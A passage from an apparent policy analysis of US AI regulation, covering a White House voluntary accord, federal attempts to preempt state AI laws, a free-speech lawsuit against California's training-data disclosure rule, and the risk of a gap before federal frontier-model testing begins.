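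The White House accord is so far only weak evidence that voluntary rules delay legislation. Cruz blocked Warner's bill on the day of the signing, but Congress was already divided and Trump opposed a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the technology had made an earlier House report on AI legislation "obsolete" and that consensus was "elusive". The accord did not satisfy the states, since California sued seven weeks later. Amodei, who had signed it, was still asking for legislation at the end of November.

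Federal efforts to override state laws are a more direct threat, because they would remove rules that already exist. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. When supporters tried to attach a similar measure to a defense bill that autumn, 36 attorneys general opposed it in a letter (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

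A private lawsuit could weaken the state laws even if Congress does nothing. SpaceXAI is challenging a California requirement to publish summaries of training data, arguing that it violates the company's freedom of speech. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that an appeals court ruling could undermine other disclosure laws. SB 53 relies heavily on disclosure, and the RAISE Act will too.

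There is a reasonable case for replacing state rules with a single federal law. A developer releases the same model in every state, and 50 different reporting systems would waste effort that could go into safety. But Khan warns that if Congress overrides the states before CAISI has the methods and staff for its new job, the state laws will be gone before the federal system works. SAFA might then be the only body regularly checking frontier models in the United States, and its members could cite its work as a reason not to hurry the federal system. Congress could prevent this gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal tests have begun.
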